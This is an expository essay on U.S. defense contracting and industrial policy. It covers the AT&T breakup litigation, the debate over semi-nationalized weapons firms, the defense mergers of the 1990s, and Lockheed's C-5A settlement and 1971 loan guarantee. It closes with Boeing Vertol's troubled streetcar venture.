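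Judge Harold Greene held a hearing to find out who was behind the draft. On 20 August he ruled in *United States v. American Tel. and Tel. Co* (Greene, 1981) that the agency had relied almost entirely on AT&T for the technical parts. AT&T employees had met agency officials at least three times, given them a box of materials and described the effects they expected from various kinds of breakup. No other private company had a chance to review the draft. Nobody at the agency seems to have been able to check the data, and its general counsel testified that "we had no information on the Bell System network planning". The only person there who claimed the necessary expertise was his deputy, and both of them were lawyers.

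Greene admitted the study anyway, because the Defense Department had held the same opinion since at least 1956 and would have expressed it without AT&T's help. But he gave it less weight than an independent study. He found that AT&T had done nothing wrong in supplying the material but criticized the agency's officials for helping the government's opponent in a lawsuit. The department may still have been right about the danger. Bolling, who shared many of its worries, wrote that divestiture would leave no single company able to guarantee service from one end of the network to the other. But the department could not judge the risk without relying on AT&T, which had the strongest interest in avoiding a breakup.

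A cabinet task force that included Defense and Commerce, but not Justice, recommended that Reagan order the case dropped, but he never did. Kauper, who had talked with Baxter about these events, recalls that James Baker, the White House chief of staff, was nervous about the political fallout. On 11 September Greene refused AT&T's request to dismiss the case and wrote that the evidence showed repeated violations of the antitrust laws. AT&T could still present its defense, but its lawyers now thought they would probably lose.

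On 8 January 1982 AT&T and the Justice Department announced a settlement. AT&T agreed to give up its 22 local operating companies but kept Western Electric, Bell Labs and its long-distance business. It was also freed from the restrictions of the 1956 decree and could sell computers. The local companies had to provide a single point of contact for national security and emergencies. The Defense Department objected that the office serving as this contact had no assured resources or authority, and Judge Greene agreed that the concern was legitimate. He approved the settlement in August, after both sides had accepted his changes. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Modification of Final Judgment* (1982) replaced the 1956 decree, and the breakup took effect on 1 January 1984.

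### Why protection held once and failed once

The Defense Department made much the same argument both times, but to different officials. Brownell wanted to end the first case, and Wilson gave him a national-security reason to do so. Baxter wanted to win the second, but AT&T might have escaped again if Smith, the attorney general, had been free to intervene. Kauper and Bolling both report that Smith had to stay out of the case. Bolling attributes this to Smith's past ties to AT&T, and Kauper believes Smith would otherwise have dismissed the case. The Federal Judicial Center says Smith backed Baxter, mainly to protect the Justice Department's independence. The recusal account of who had formal authority is better supported, though Smith may also have sympathized with Baxter.

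The second case was also much more public. In the first, Brownell's department negotiated in private, and Meaney signed the settlement without hearing a witness. By the summer of 1981 Greene had heard the government's whole case in open court, so a presidential order to drop it would have looked like interference. A federal law called the Tunney Act also required him to decide whether any settlement was in the public interest. The earlier intervention gave him a reason to watch the later one closely. In his 1982 opinion he recounted the letters of the 1950s and wrote that AT&T's cooperation with the Defense and Justice Departments did not "instill confidence" in their motives.

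AT&T's interests had also changed. In 1956 it gave up businesses it hardly wanted to keep Western Electric. By 1981 it badly wanted to sell computers, and its executives saw the local companies as the least profitable part of the system. If AT&T gave up the local companies, it could keep Western Electric and Bell Labs and get out of the 1956 decree. Once it preferred that bargain to the risk of losing in court, the Defense Department was defending a structure that AT&T had decided to abandon. The settlement broke up the unified network that Weinberger had tried to save, but it left AT&T and Western Electric together, as Wilson had wanted in the 1950s.

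## Whether the large weapons firms were private in name only

AT&T did important work for the military, but most of its revenue came from telephone customers. Weidenbaum's *An Exploratory Analysis of Defense/Space Companies* (1965) put orders from the Defense Department and NASA at about 4 percent of the company's sales in fiscal 1962. For Lockheed, which made aircraft and missiles, the figure was 81 percent. Lockheed had shareholders and a board like any other corporation, but by the end of the 1960s several critics thought that firms that relied so heavily on government orders were private in name only.

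The critics' thesis of semi-nationalization starts from the normal role of private owners, who put up the capital, lose money when a project fails, decide what to make and run the business as they like. The critics argued that in the weapons industry the government had taken over all of this, leaving the owners with the legal title and the profits. The government supplied factories and working capital, bore the risk through cost-plus contracts, chose the products and wrote rules for running the firm into its contracts.

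Even if all of this is true, it doesn't follow that the firms were really public unless ownership consists of nothing more than these functions. Someone who thinks a firm is private as long as its owners keep the profits and can turn a customer away could accept every one of these facts and still reject the conclusion.

### The critics and their remedies

The mildest version of this argument came from the government. In April 1962 a committee under President Kennedy's budget director, David Bell, reported on federal contracting for research. Lofgren (2021) writes in *Government in-house talent and the Bell Report of 1962* that the Bell Report, which is unrelated to the telephone company, recommended that the government keep relying heavily on private contractors but also keep enough competence of its own. Kennedy (1962) concluded that federal salaries had to be comparable with private ones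 and urged Congress to reform them that year. A subcommittee of the Defense Department's advisory Defense Science Board (1962) mostly agreed with the Bell Report.

The political scientist H. L. Nieburg was more alarmed. In his 1966 book *In the Name of Science* he described a "contract state", in which private firms did the government's work with public money while the government lost the ability to judge what it was buying. He wanted the government to rebuild its own technical staff.

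Weidenbaum, an economist whose research NASA partly funded, was more interested in what the government did to the firms. Its contracts set rules for their financial reporting, planning methods, overtime, foreign purchases, patents, pay and even gifts to charity. The government wrote these rules alone, whereas a regulated telephone company could argue its case before a commission. One contractor argued that leasing computers was cheaper than buying them because they soon became obsolete. The General Accounting Office replied that the government was paying most of the rent and so "should have the right to manage" the equipment.

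Weidenbaum thought the term "semi-nationalized" might sometimes be justified, but in 1965 he proposed only further study. In *Arms and the American economy* (Weidenbaum, 1968), he called his view a "domestic convergence hypothesis", meaning that the contractors and their government customer were becoming more alike.

In 1969 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith published a New York Times article titled "The Big Defense Firms Are Really Public Firms and Should be Nationalized", according to Acquisition Talk's *Are defense firms really public firms?* (2018). Time's *The Troubled Blue Yonder* explains that under his proposal, the government would use U.S. bonds to buy out the shareholders of any firm that depended on government business beyond a certain level. Time saw some logic in this, since the government could keep skilled teams together when orders were slack, but thought that few Americans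 would like the idea.

The number of firms affected would have depended on Galbraith's threshold. By Weidenbaum's figures, a 75 percent threshold would have covered seven of the largest contractors, including Lockheed, McDonnell and North American Aviation. A 50 percent threshold would have added ten more, among them Boeing at 65 percent and General Dynamics at 64.5 percent. These percentages are rough because they leave out subcontracts and compare a year's contract awards with a year's sales. Republic Aviation's awards, for example, exceeded its sales.

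Seymour Melman, an industrial engineer at Columbia University, went furthest in his diagnosis. In *Pentagon Capitalism* (1970), he argued that the Defense Department had a formal central management with detailed procedures for controlling the firms. In a later passage in the Marxists Internet Archive's *Neither Capitalism nor Socialism*, he called the result an American form of state capitalism and added that the department timed its contracts to keep the major firms busy. He wanted the military economy to shrink and its engineers to move to civilian work, and he did not want the government to own the firms.

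The diagnosis also appealed to people who disliked government ownership. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, published an analysis warning that private enterprise could lose many of the qualities that distinguish it from government. Charlie Cray and Lee Drutman revived Galbraith's proposal in 2005, as Stanton recounts in *Why It's Time to Nationalize the US Defense Industry*. Acquisition Talk objected that nothing would slow the military's adoption of new technology more than full nationalization.

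### What the firms' accounts showed

Weidenbaum tested some of these claims by comparing six aerospace firms with six commercial companies of similar size. The aerospace firms were Lockheed, McDonnell, North American, Boeing, Douglas and United Aircraft, all of which did at least half their business with the military and NASA. The commercial companies, which included National Steel, Union Carbide and American Can, ranked near them on Fortune's list of the largest manufacturers.

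| 1962 | Aerospace firms | Commercial firms |
|---|---|---|
| Total sales | $7.5 billion | $7.6 billion |
| Profit on sales | 2.2% | 5.2% |
| Profit on owners' investment | 13.8% | 9.2% |
| Sales per dollar of company assets | $2.50 | $1.20 |
| Company-owned plant as a share of sales | 7% | 26% |
| Share of profit paid out as dividends | 38% | 66% |

Defense executives usually quoted profit on sales, which made their business look poor. Their shareholders nevertheless earned more on their money than the commercial firms' shareholders did, because each dollar they invested supported far more sales:

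profit ÷ investment = (profit ÷ sales) × (sales ÷ investment)

The aerospace firms sold about $6.30 worth of goods for each dollar their owners had invested, while the commercial firms sold about $1.80. The two groups had nearly the same total sales, so the table implies that the aerospace owners had invested about $1.2 billion and the commercial owners about $4.3 billion.

Government-owned factories account for part of this gap. The aerospace firms' own plant was worth about $0.5 billion, compared with about $2 billion for the commercial firms. But the aerospace firms also had fewer other assets, such as inventory and unpaid customer bills, at roughly $2.5 billion compared with $4.4 billion. Progress payments, which firms received before delivery, probably explain some of that difference.

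The critics were right that the government supplied the defense firms' capital. The comparison covers a single year and probably exaggerates the government's contribution, because steel mills and chemical works need more equipment than aircraft assembly lines, whoever owns them. But the choice of companies is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Weidenbaum estimated that the commercial firms needed $1.40 of plant and equipment for each dollar of value they added to their materials, while the aerospace firms needed only 20 cents. The government also paid for about 90 percent of the research and development in the defense firms' industries, compared with 40 percent elsewhere.

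The government carried only part of the large weapons firms' risk. If it had carried all of it, lenders should have treated the firms as very safe. Instead, Moody's rated their bonds lower-medium grade or speculative, below the commercial companies' bonds. Stock investors also paid less for each dollar of the aerospace firms' earnings. A cost-plus contract protected a firm from overruns on that contract, but the government could still cancel it, give the next one to a competitor, or take back profits it considered excessive through a process called renegotiation. The government did sometimes protect a whole company, as when it guaranteed loans to Lockheed in 1971, but investors in 1962 could hardly count on that.

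### What owners and managers still controlled

The best reason for calling the firms private is that their owners kept the profits left after renegotiation. Aerospace firms earned more than commercial firms but paid smaller dividends, about 5 percent of the owners' investment compared with about 6 percent. The rest of the profits stayed in the business and still belonged to the shareholders.

Whether the government really chose the products is harder to establish. It had the final word, but it was often choosing from what the firms had offered. Herbert York described "hard-sell technologists" who pressed the government to buy weapons it had not asked for. Weidenbaum also pointed out that a company that had worked on a weapon for years had a great deal of technical authority when it negotiated contract changes. The government knew that a second company starting afresh would probably do the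 remaining work less well and at a higher price.

Melman's evidence about the timing of contracts is ambiguous for the same reason. A central management might spread out orders to keep all its divisions working. But a customer that could not replace its suppliers would do the same, and in that case the firms would hold the power.

Outside the military market the firms showed much less initiative. When orders fell in 1964 and 1965, according to Weidenbaum, they attended conferences on civilian work and subscribed to studies of it, but generally waited for a government request before spending much of their own money. Some of their main new ventures were cost-plus contracts to run training centers for the Job Corps, a federal program for unemployed young people. He concluded that enterprise and risk-taking seemed to have passed from the firms to the government. That may be too strong for the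 way firms sold weapons, but it fits how they approached civilian work.

Managers could also legally refuse work. Intel refused to join the VHSIC program and lost little because it had plenty of other customers. Lockheed could turn down a particular contract, but it could hardly give up the customer that accounted for 81 percent of its sales. Weidenbaum called such suppliers "captive" because their attempts to enter other markets had consistently failed. The right to refuse was therefore least useful to the firms that Galbraith wanted to nationalize.

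"Semi-nationalized" describes these firms better than "private in name only". The government supplied most of the capital and had a great deal of say in how they operated, but the owners still had money at stake, and the firms had enough expertise to influence what the government bought.

### The mergers after 1993

The large weapons firms were separate enough from the government that the Defense Department could not merge them by order when the Cold War ended. As Dubach recounts in *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors*, Defense Secretary Les Aspin and his deputy, William Perry, invited the firms' chief executives to dinner in 1993 and told them that most of their companies would not survive the coming budget cuts. They said the government could afford roughly one prime contractor for each kind of equipment and would not block mergers. Norman Augustine, who ran Martin Marietta, called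 the dinner the Last Supper. His company merged with Lockheed in 1995, and Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas two years later.

According to the Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022), the number of aerospace and defense prime contractors fell from 51 to 5 in the 1990s. The remaining five were Lockheed Martin, Boeing, Raytheon, General Dynamics and Northrop Grumman. A few other companies, such as the shipbuilder Huntington Ingalls, still sell whole systems to the military, but most categories of system have very few suppliers.

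| Weapons category | U.S. suppliers in 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The government used its position as the main customer to reshape the industry, and became more dependent on the firms that remained. Typically, 50 to 60 percent of the Defense Department's contract money goes to contracts with at least two bidders, but for major weapons and equipment the share is only 15 to 40 percent. Contractors can also use their rights over designs and technical data to keep the department from buying spare parts or upgrades from other firms. The department acknowledged that studies had found no strong link between the industry's mergers and the prices of weapons programs. It was more worried about weaker innovation and fragile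 supply, and recommended that future mergers be examined more closely.

### Lockheed Martin in 2025

Lockheed Martin, the largest of the five, now makes about 94 percent of its sales to or through the U.S. government. Its *Form 10-K* for 2025 reports sales of $75.0 billion, of which 72 percent came from the U.S. government, including 63 percent from the Defense Department. The other 28 percent came from international customers, but the U.S. government handled about 77 percent of those sales under its program for selling arms to allies. Dubach gives a similar figure, 92.5 percent, probably because he also counts foreign sales that pass through the government. He puts the government's share at 55 percent for RTX, the former Raytheon, and defense at about 36 percent of Boeing's revenue in 2024. Boeing is thus much less dependent than it was in 1962, even though it absorbed McDonnell.

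The government still owns about a quarter of the floor space that Lockheed Martin uses. The share is nearly two-thirds in the aeronautics division, which builds the F-35 fighter, and almost zero in the space division. The government also audits the company's costs and approves its accounting and purchasing systems. When work starts before the two sides have agreed on a price, the government can impose the terms, and has done so.

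Lockheed Martin bears more risk than the cost-plus model would suggest. Some of its development work is fixed-price, and in the second quarter of 2025 it recorded a loss on a classified aeronautics contract. The company warns investors that it may not bid on some future programs because of such risks. So its managers can still refuse work, though they have few other customers.

The owners do very well. Lockheed Martin's *2025 Annual Report* shows net earnings of $5.0 billion, or 6.7 percent of sales, and equity of only $6.7 billion, for a return on equity of about 75 percent. That figure is misleading because the company finances itself largely with debt and has bought back many of its own shares. Its earnings were about 18 percent of equity and debt combined. Quartr's *Lockheed Martin (LMT) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026) reports that the company paid $3.1 billion in dividends and spent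 $3.0 billion on buybacks in 2025. Shareholders therefore received more than the year's profit, whereas the aerospace firms of 1962 paid out 38 percent of their profits as dividends.

On 7 January 2026 President Trump moved to limit such payments in an executive order, *Prioritizing the Warfighter in Defense Contracting* (Executive Office of the President, 2026). The order required the department to add a clause to new and renewed defense contracts barring buybacks and other distributions to owners while a contractor is underperforming. The law firm Reed Smith noted that the order did not define underperformance. Lockheed Martin expected the restrictions to apply only after the department found that a contractor had failed to meet specific requirements, and said the restrictions could also affect executives' pay. Unlike renegotiation, which had let the government take back profits it thought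 excessive, the clause could stop a company from distributing profits that nobody disputed.

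## Rescues and congressional districts as sources of contractor power

The government had stopped Lockheed's dividends once before, in 1971, when it guaranteed up to $250 million of new bank loans to the company and barred it from paying common shareholders anything until it had repaid them. Lockheed needed the money badly enough to accept, but it had also got Congress to pass a law for its benefit. A firm that depends on the government can gain power over it because the firm's failure would hurt the government too, or because its work employs voters in many congressional districts.

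### The C-5A contract

Lockheed's troubles began with the C-5A, a military transport for equipment too large for existing cargo jets. In September 1965, the Defense Department chose Lockheed to build it under a single fixed-price contract for design, testing and production. The department combined the three to stop firms from bidding too low on development and making up the loss on production, when they no longer had a rival. *C-5A Wing Modification* (1982), a report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, shows that the board evaluating the bids unanimously recommended Boeing. Lockheed's bid was about $300 million lower, and the department overruled the board.

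Lockheed had underestimated the engineering work and deliberately set its subcontract costs too low. The Vietnam War then pushed up suppliers' prices. In June 1968 senior officials agreed to restrict internal reports of the rising costs, partly to protect Lockheed's commercial position. That November A. Ernest Fitzgerald, an Air Force cost analyst, told a congressional subcommittee that the overrun was about $2 billion. According to Time's *Honesty Redeemed*, he was then cut off from cost information on major weapons.

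The Air Force limited its order to 81 aircraft, and Lockheed formally appealed in January 1970. The fixed price should have left the company with most of the loss, but government money kept it going during the dispute. Defense auditors reported that the Air Force had already overpaid Lockheed by about $400 million, a claim GAO later examined. Congress also authorized $200 million of interim funding, paid through a special bank account. GAO noted that Lockheed could not use this money for certain costs, including research it had chosen itself.

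In January 1971 Deputy Defense Secretary David Packard offered Lockheed a choice between accepting a fixed loss of $200 million and going to court. Daniel Haughton, Lockheed's chairman, chose court, expecting the Defense Department to keep paying Lockheed during the case. Packard then told him that the department knew of no precedent for paying on a contract in litigation. Lockheed was about a month from running out of money for its military production lines, and Haughton settled. Time's *Lockheed's Rough Ride with Rolls-Royce* put the agreed loss at $240 million, but GAO later put it at $200 million.

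In May the Air Force converted the agreement to a cost-reimbursement contract with a fixed loss. Lockheed would absorb that loss, and the government would repay the rest of its costs, including any further overrun, but would add no fee. It also freed Lockheed from paying for defects in aircraft already delivered. Within four months two wing tests failed, and the Air Force eventually began a $1.5 billion program to replace the wings. GAO's *C-5A Wing Modification Program* (1983) concluded that Lockheed had a legal duty to do much of this work at cost. The Air Force overlooked that duty and awarded new contracts with about $150 million in fees.

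The Defense Department's dependence on Lockheed explains this first rescue fairly well. The department feared that Lockheed's collapse would stop the C-5A program, and GAO agreed that the Air Force had little choice but to accept the defective planes. Lockheed did not control the negotiations, though, because Packard could bankrupt it by withholding payments. He used that threat to force the company to take a large loss, but he could not make it bear the whole overrun without endangering the program.

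### The loan guarantee

Three days after the settlement, Rolls-Royce collapsed. The British company was making the engines for Lockheed's new airliner, the L-1011 TriStar, which had no military customer. Lockheed had already borrowed $400 million from 24 banks and was arranging to borrow more. According to GAO's *Implementation Of Emergency Loan Guarantee Act* (1972), the banks then refused to lend more unless the U.S. government guaranteed repayment. The British government also refused to support the engine without an American guarantee of aid to Lockheed.

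By August Lockheed had $652.4 million tied up in TriStar development and unfinished planes, almost 70 percent of its current assets. It could not turn those into cash that year, and without them its current liabilities exceeded its current assets by $38.5 million. Haughton said the company would fail if the TriStar failed.

Time's *The Lockheed Bailout Battle* describes the lobbying that followed. Lockheed estimated that its failure would cost 60,000 jobs, including those at suppliers and other businesses. Subcontractors, airlines and banks could lose up to $1 billion they had put into the TriStar. Nixon administration officials called bankers and industrialists, who called their congressmen. Aerospace workers organized a boycott of Wisconsin cheese and beer to pressure the state's senator William Proxmire, who led the opposition. The House approved the guarantee by 192 votes to 189. The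 Senate passed it by 49 to 48 on 2 August, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 164*, and it became law a week later.

The U.S. Congress' *Emergency Loan Guarantee Act* (1971) covered major businesses in general, but only Lockheed ever applied. A board of the Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission could guarantee up to $250 million in loans. The banks had to certify that they would not lend without the guarantee. If bad management had caused the company's trouble, the board had to require management changes before guaranteeing a loan.

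The other terms gave the government more control over Lockheed than most of its weapons contracts did. Lockheed needed permission from the board and the banks to merge, buy another company or start a major new civilian venture. It pledged property and subsidiary shares with a book value of $250.5 million as collateral, and the banks agreed to put the government's claim on it ahead of their own. The airlines that had ordered TriStars agreed to advance another $100 million.

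Lockheed paid the government a fee of 2.3 percent a year on the guaranteed loans, which peaked at $245 million in September 1974. In October 1977 the company and its banks ended the guarantee early and replaced the last of the loans with ordinary credit. Staats (1978) reported in *Implementation of the Emergency Loan Guarantee Act* that the government had collected $26.5 million in fees and earned $4.9 million in interest on them. After $0.9 million in expenses, it had about $30.5 million left for the Treasury.

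That money paid the government for taking a risk, so earning it does not mean the government got a good price. Suppose the government would have lost half of the guaranteed money in a default, even after selling the collateral. A 2.3 percent fee would then cover its expected losses only if the chance of default was below 4.6 percent a year. The banks probably thought the chance was higher, since they would not lend without the guarantee. GAO expected Lockheed to earn enough cash to repay the loans, but in October 1972 the company had firm orders for only 117 TriStars and needed to sell about 275 to recover its costs.

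### Whether defense, jobs or the banks decided the vote

The defense argument for the guarantee was weak. Packard, the Defense Department's own witness, endorsed it before the Senate Banking Committee, but Time reported his view that a Lockheed failure would cause "troublesome" problems and not a "disaster". He also warned against setting a precedent for helping any company that got into trouble. Executives at rival firms were already considering which parts of Lockheed they might buy, so other owners could probably have continued some of its military programs.

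The law's terms suggest that the rescue was meant to protect jobs. The law allowed a guarantee only if the borrower's failure to keep supplying goods or services would seriously harm the economy or employment, nationally or in a region. The board did not have to find any military need, and the defense secretary was not a member. When the Senate passed the bill, President Richard Nixon first praised it for saving "tens of thousands of jobs" and only afterward mentioned that Lockheed was the nation's largest defense contractor (American Presidency Project). GAO also concluded from the legislative history that Congress mainly wanted to prevent the economic damage of a collapse.

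The banks had a different kind of influence, because their refusal to lend made the guarantee necessary. They also had $400 million at stake. But they had to give the government first claim on the collateral, which would have cost them money if Lockheed had failed anyway.

The bill would have failed in the Senate if one supporter had voted against it. The jobs argument seems to have persuaded the most people, but either of the other arguments could have won the deciding vote. Lockheed's familiarity as a defense supplier may also have helped, even if the Defense Department could have managed without the company.

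### The follow-on and the bail-out

James Kurth, a political scientist at Swarthmore College, thought Lockheed's rescue was part of a pattern. He called one half of it the "follow-on imperative". He argued that when a major production line was running out of work, the Defense Department tended to give it a new contract for a technically better but structurally similar weapon. Boeing built the Minuteman missile and then Minuteman III. Lockheed built the Polaris submarine missile, then Poseidon, then Trident.

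The other half was the "bail-out imperative", in which the government helps a contractor in financial trouble. Kurth's examples in the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Defense Industrial Base* (1977) include General Dynamics, which lost so much on its Convair 880 airliner that it needed the contract for the F-111 fighter-bomber to avoid bankruptcy. He thought officials' military reasons for buying such weapons often didn't explain why they bought that weapon, from that company, at that time.

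In his 1977 testimony, Kurth also predicted what would happen at four production lines whose work was ending, so his theory can be checked against what happened later.

| Production line | Work ending | What Kurth expected | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockwell | B-1 bomber | Partial compensation from the space shuttle | Shuttle work, then a revived B-1 |
| Boeing | Minuteman III | The MX missile or a cruise missile | Air-launched cruise missile |
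| Lockheed-Georgia | C-5A and C-141 modifications | Pressure to turn the C-5A into a missile launcher | New C-5A wings and more C-5s |
| Vought | A-7 attack aircraft | Pressure to allow exports | No new combat aircraft of its own |

Kurth was right about Boeing, which won the cruise missile contract, though it had to compete with General Dynamics for it. Lockheed-Georgia got plenty of other work but not the missile launcher. Its wing contract looks like a follow-on because the Air Force awarded it without competition, but GAO found that no other company wanted the job and that only Lockheed had the expertise to do it on time. Vought fits the theory worst. Kurth had recommended letting both Vought and Lockheed-Georgia shrink, so he evidently did not think the government had to save every production line.

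The timing of awards is also weaker evidence of rescues than it looks. Kurth counted about ten major production lines. If each line's main contract lasted ten years, one would run out every year on average, so almost any new award would come soon after some line had lost its work. A better test is whether the award went to that line rather than to one of the other nine. Even then, a company that has just built a missile may win the next missile contract because of its experience.

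The Cato Institute's *Defense Monopoly* places the start of protection for production lines later than Kurth does. It argues that this protection came with the end of the Cold War, when mistakes in the defense budget no longer seemed so dangerous and Congress could put jobs ahead of military preferences. *Eliminating Excess Defense Production*, in Issues in Science and Technology, similarly argues that shrinking budgets turned defense into a jobs program. The Lockheed guarantee counts against this view because Congress was already voting to save jobs in 1971, although the guarantee supported an airliner rather than a weapon.

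Kurth (1984) concluded in *Why We Buy The Weapons We Do* that no single theory, including his own imperatives, explained all weapons buying. His imperatives did not easily account for the decision to put several independently aimed warheads on each missile, for which he found strategic and bureaucratic explanations more plausible. They are most useful for explaining why officials felt pressure to help a particular firm, and less reliable for predicting which weapon they would buy.

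### Spreading the work

In 1977 Kurth suggested that contractors share the work on major weapons, as when General Dynamics had Grumman build the rear fuselage of the F-111. He thought this would make it easier to end a program, because no region would lose all its work at once. Critics of the weapons industry expect sharing to make programs harder to end. A region that loses only a few hundred jobs may suffer less, but many more members of Congress then have some reason to object.

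A prime contractor can use this because it chooses most of its own subcontractors. It can place work in states that have little of it, or favor a supplier in the district of an important committee member. It then gives each congressional office the total jobs and spending for its state or district. Suppliers, unions and mayors can make the same case to their own representatives, who may listen to them more readily than to the prime contractor.

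Rockwell spread work on the B-1 bomber over nearly every state. Lockheed Martin does the same with the F-35 fighter and publishes a map of the program's suppliers and jobs. Such maps often exaggerate a program's local importance because they can count a firm that sells a few bolts as a supplier and include jobs that depend only indirectly on the aircraft.

A wide spread of suppliers does not prove that a contractor was seeking votes in Congress. Aircraft have thousands of parts, and the firms that specialize in them are already in many states. Commercial manufacturers divide up their work too. Northrop's chairman told the same 1977 hearings that Boeing had given his company a contract worth more than $600 million to build the main fuselage of the 747 airliner. Showing political intent would require evidence that the prime contractor chose a more expensive or less capable supplier because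 of its location.

The B-1 bomber's suppliers did not stop President Jimmy Carter from canceling production in 1977, when Rockwell had started on only a few prototypes. President Ronald Reagan revived the bomber in 1981, and Rockwell built 100. The suppliers had helped keep up support for it, but Reagan had also promised to build up the armed forces, so he might have revived it without them. A national network of suppliers also failed to save Lockheed Martin's F-22 fighter. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Vanishing Arsenal of Airpower* reports that the Defense Department proposed in its fiscal 2010 budget to end production of both the F-22 and the C-17 transport. The F-22 line closed, leaving the F-35 as the country's only fighter of its generation in production.

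The Defense Department tried to cancel the C-130J transport in 2005 but backed down within months. A group of senators had asked President George W. Bush to overrule the decision. *Taxpayers Carry Load*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, says the plane's supporters claimed that cancellation would cost up to $2 billion, more than four times the ceiling in the contract. The senators had reason to protect local work, but the department may also have believed the claim about cost.

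Members of Congress rarely say in public that they are voting for local jobs. *Politics and Defense Capabilities* (2014), an article in Strategic Studies Quarterly, found that they usually justify their changes to military programs by citing future markets, national security or the defense industrial base. Their speeches are therefore a poor guide to their motives, and researchers have looked for those motives in voting records.

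### Do subcontracts change votes?

Comparing votes with local contracts can easily mislead. Suppose 90 percent of the members who favor high military spending vote for a bomber, and 20 percent of the other members do, whether or not their districts have a subcontractor. Suppose also that 60 of the 100 members with a subcontractor in their district favor high spending, compared with 30 of the 100 members without one. The bomber then gets 62 votes from members with a subcontractor and 41 from members without, even though the subcontracts did not change anyone's vote.

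A researcher can correct for this by comparing members of Congress with similar views. But that may hide some of the influence of contracts, because a district with many defense workers is more likely to elect someone who favors military spending. The contracts could then affect votes in Congress by affecting who gets elected, before any lobbying begins.

Records of prime contracts don't fully show where the money went, because they assign each award to the prime contractor's location even when that contractor passes much of the money on to firms elsewhere. For *The Political Economy of Defense Contracting* (1991), the political scientist Kenneth Mayer obtained subcontract data for individual congressional districts, which were the right data for testing whether spreading the work wins support. He concluded that the usual beliefs about politics and defense contracts were oversimplified and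 mostly wrong.

Most quantitative studies have agreed with him. *The American Warfare State*, a later book on the domestic politics of military spending, says that most found no systematic effect of local economic benefits on members' support for military spending, or found one in only a handful of cases. The book argues that these studies overlooked a smaller group of members because they didn't account for how much the local economy relied on defense work. A plant with 2,000 workers matters little to the economy of Los Angeles but may support much of a rural county. After accounting for this reliance, the book finds that members from dependent areas have a strong interest in continued military spending.

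This result suggests that a contractor may not benefit from spreading its work as thinly as possible. A few dozen jobs in every district may not make any of them reliant on the program, while a large plant in a small town can give its representative a strong reason to fight for it. The contractor still needs a majority in Congress, so it might do best with several such plants and many smaller suppliers spread across other districts. But support for military spending doesn't guarantee support for a particular aircraft, because members who want more defense money can still disagree about which program should get it.

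### Do political connections win contracts?

How politics affects who gets a contract is a separate question. A company could win a contract through its connections and then lose the program in a later budget, or win on merit and then use its suppliers to protect the program.

The evidence that connections help firms win awards is stronger. Agca (2023), summarized in ProMarket, compared politically active and inactive firms before and after a surge in defense spending. Firms that lobbied got larger contracts after the surge. The gains were greater for smaller firms and those with worse operating performance, which makes it less likely that the best contractors simply happened to lobby more. The results held without the ten largest contractors, and politically connected firms outside the defense industry had no similar gain. But the data don't show why some firms became politically active,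 so some other difference between firms may account for part of the result.

Duchin dealt with this problem by studying campaign contributions in close elections, where chance largely determines which firm's candidate wins. Firms that had backed the winners were more likely to get federal contracts, and their contracts were larger and longer, with fewer competing bids and weaker incentives to perform well. They were also more successful at renegotiating amounts and deadlines, which is especially relevant to weapons firms because Lockheed's C-5A settlement was a renegotiation. However, the study covers federal contracts of all kinds, and it measures the value of a political connection without showing that a member's votes decided an award.

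A contractor's most useful political ties may be to local representatives. *Does a company's political power affect its success in obtaining federal contracts?* summarizes a study by Stephen P. Ferris and colleagues of firms in the S&P 1500 stock index from 1999 to 2019. Firms with more political power won more and larger contracts on better terms, and ties to politicians from the places where they operated helped more than ties to national figures. The researchers think local politicians help because they want to protect employers in their districts. A company that opens plants in more districts could therefore gain more allies for its next bid, even if those plants do little to change votes on the weapons it already makes.

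## Why defense firms failed in civilian markets

A weapons firm with allies in Congress could often keep a program funded, but sometimes the orders stopped anyway and it had to look for other customers. How well it sold to them is a good test of whether it was free to leave the Defense Department. Many chipmakers had succeeded in civilian markets because manufacturers there wanted nearly the same circuits. Aircraft companies usually needed a new product as well as new buyers, and their best-known attempts, in the 1970s, ended in heavy losses.

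To replace military sales, a firm could convert by moving its own staff, equipment and technology into civilian products, or diversify by buying a company that already had civilian customers.

### Boeing's streetcars

Boeing Vertol, Boeing's helicopter division near Philadelphia, was losing orders for its Chinook as the Vietnam War wound down. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Defense Companies* (1992), part of a study for Congress, Vertol's managers chose to build streetcars because they expected American cities to buy about 2,000 in the 1970s and had the use of a former locomotive works. The federal Urban Mass Transportation Administration, which paid 80 percent of the cost of cities' transit equipment, also wanted cities to adopt a standard car that a manufacturer could mass-produce.

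In May 1973 Boston's transit authority ordered 175 trolley cars from Boeing, and San Francisco initially ordered 80. Boeing agreed to a schedule that left no time to test the new design thoroughly, so its engineers removed unsatisfactory parts and modified cars on the production line. The first cars entered service in Boston in December 1976. Within weeks their brakes and other major components had problems, and Boeing made more than 65 design changes in the first year. *Trolley Settlement To Aid Green Line* (The Harvard Crimson, 1979) cites a state legislator who said the cars had a history of derailments. In June 1978 Boston, which had received 135 cars, refused to take any more.

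GAO's *Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority's Termination of Contract for Light Rail Vehicles* (1980) gives the terms of the settlement that followed in November 1979. Boeing kept the last 40 cars and paid Boston $40 million, less $5.6 million for unpaid bills and other items. It also supplied repair kits worth at least $20 million. The whole project had cost only $68.3 million. In return, Boston gave up its warranties when 41 of its cars did not run. Boeing's poor design was one reason the cars did not run, but accidents, the authority's negligence and its habit of stripping some cars for parts also contributed. GAO did not try to determine how much each was to blame.

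Boeing's engineers eventually solved the problem. Chicago ordered 200 cars for its elevated railway in 1974 and allowed a long testing period, and those cars ran well for years. *Defense Companies* describes the improved cars in San Francisco as reliable, but *History in Motion*, published by the city's transit agency, SFMTA, refers to their "frequent breakdowns".

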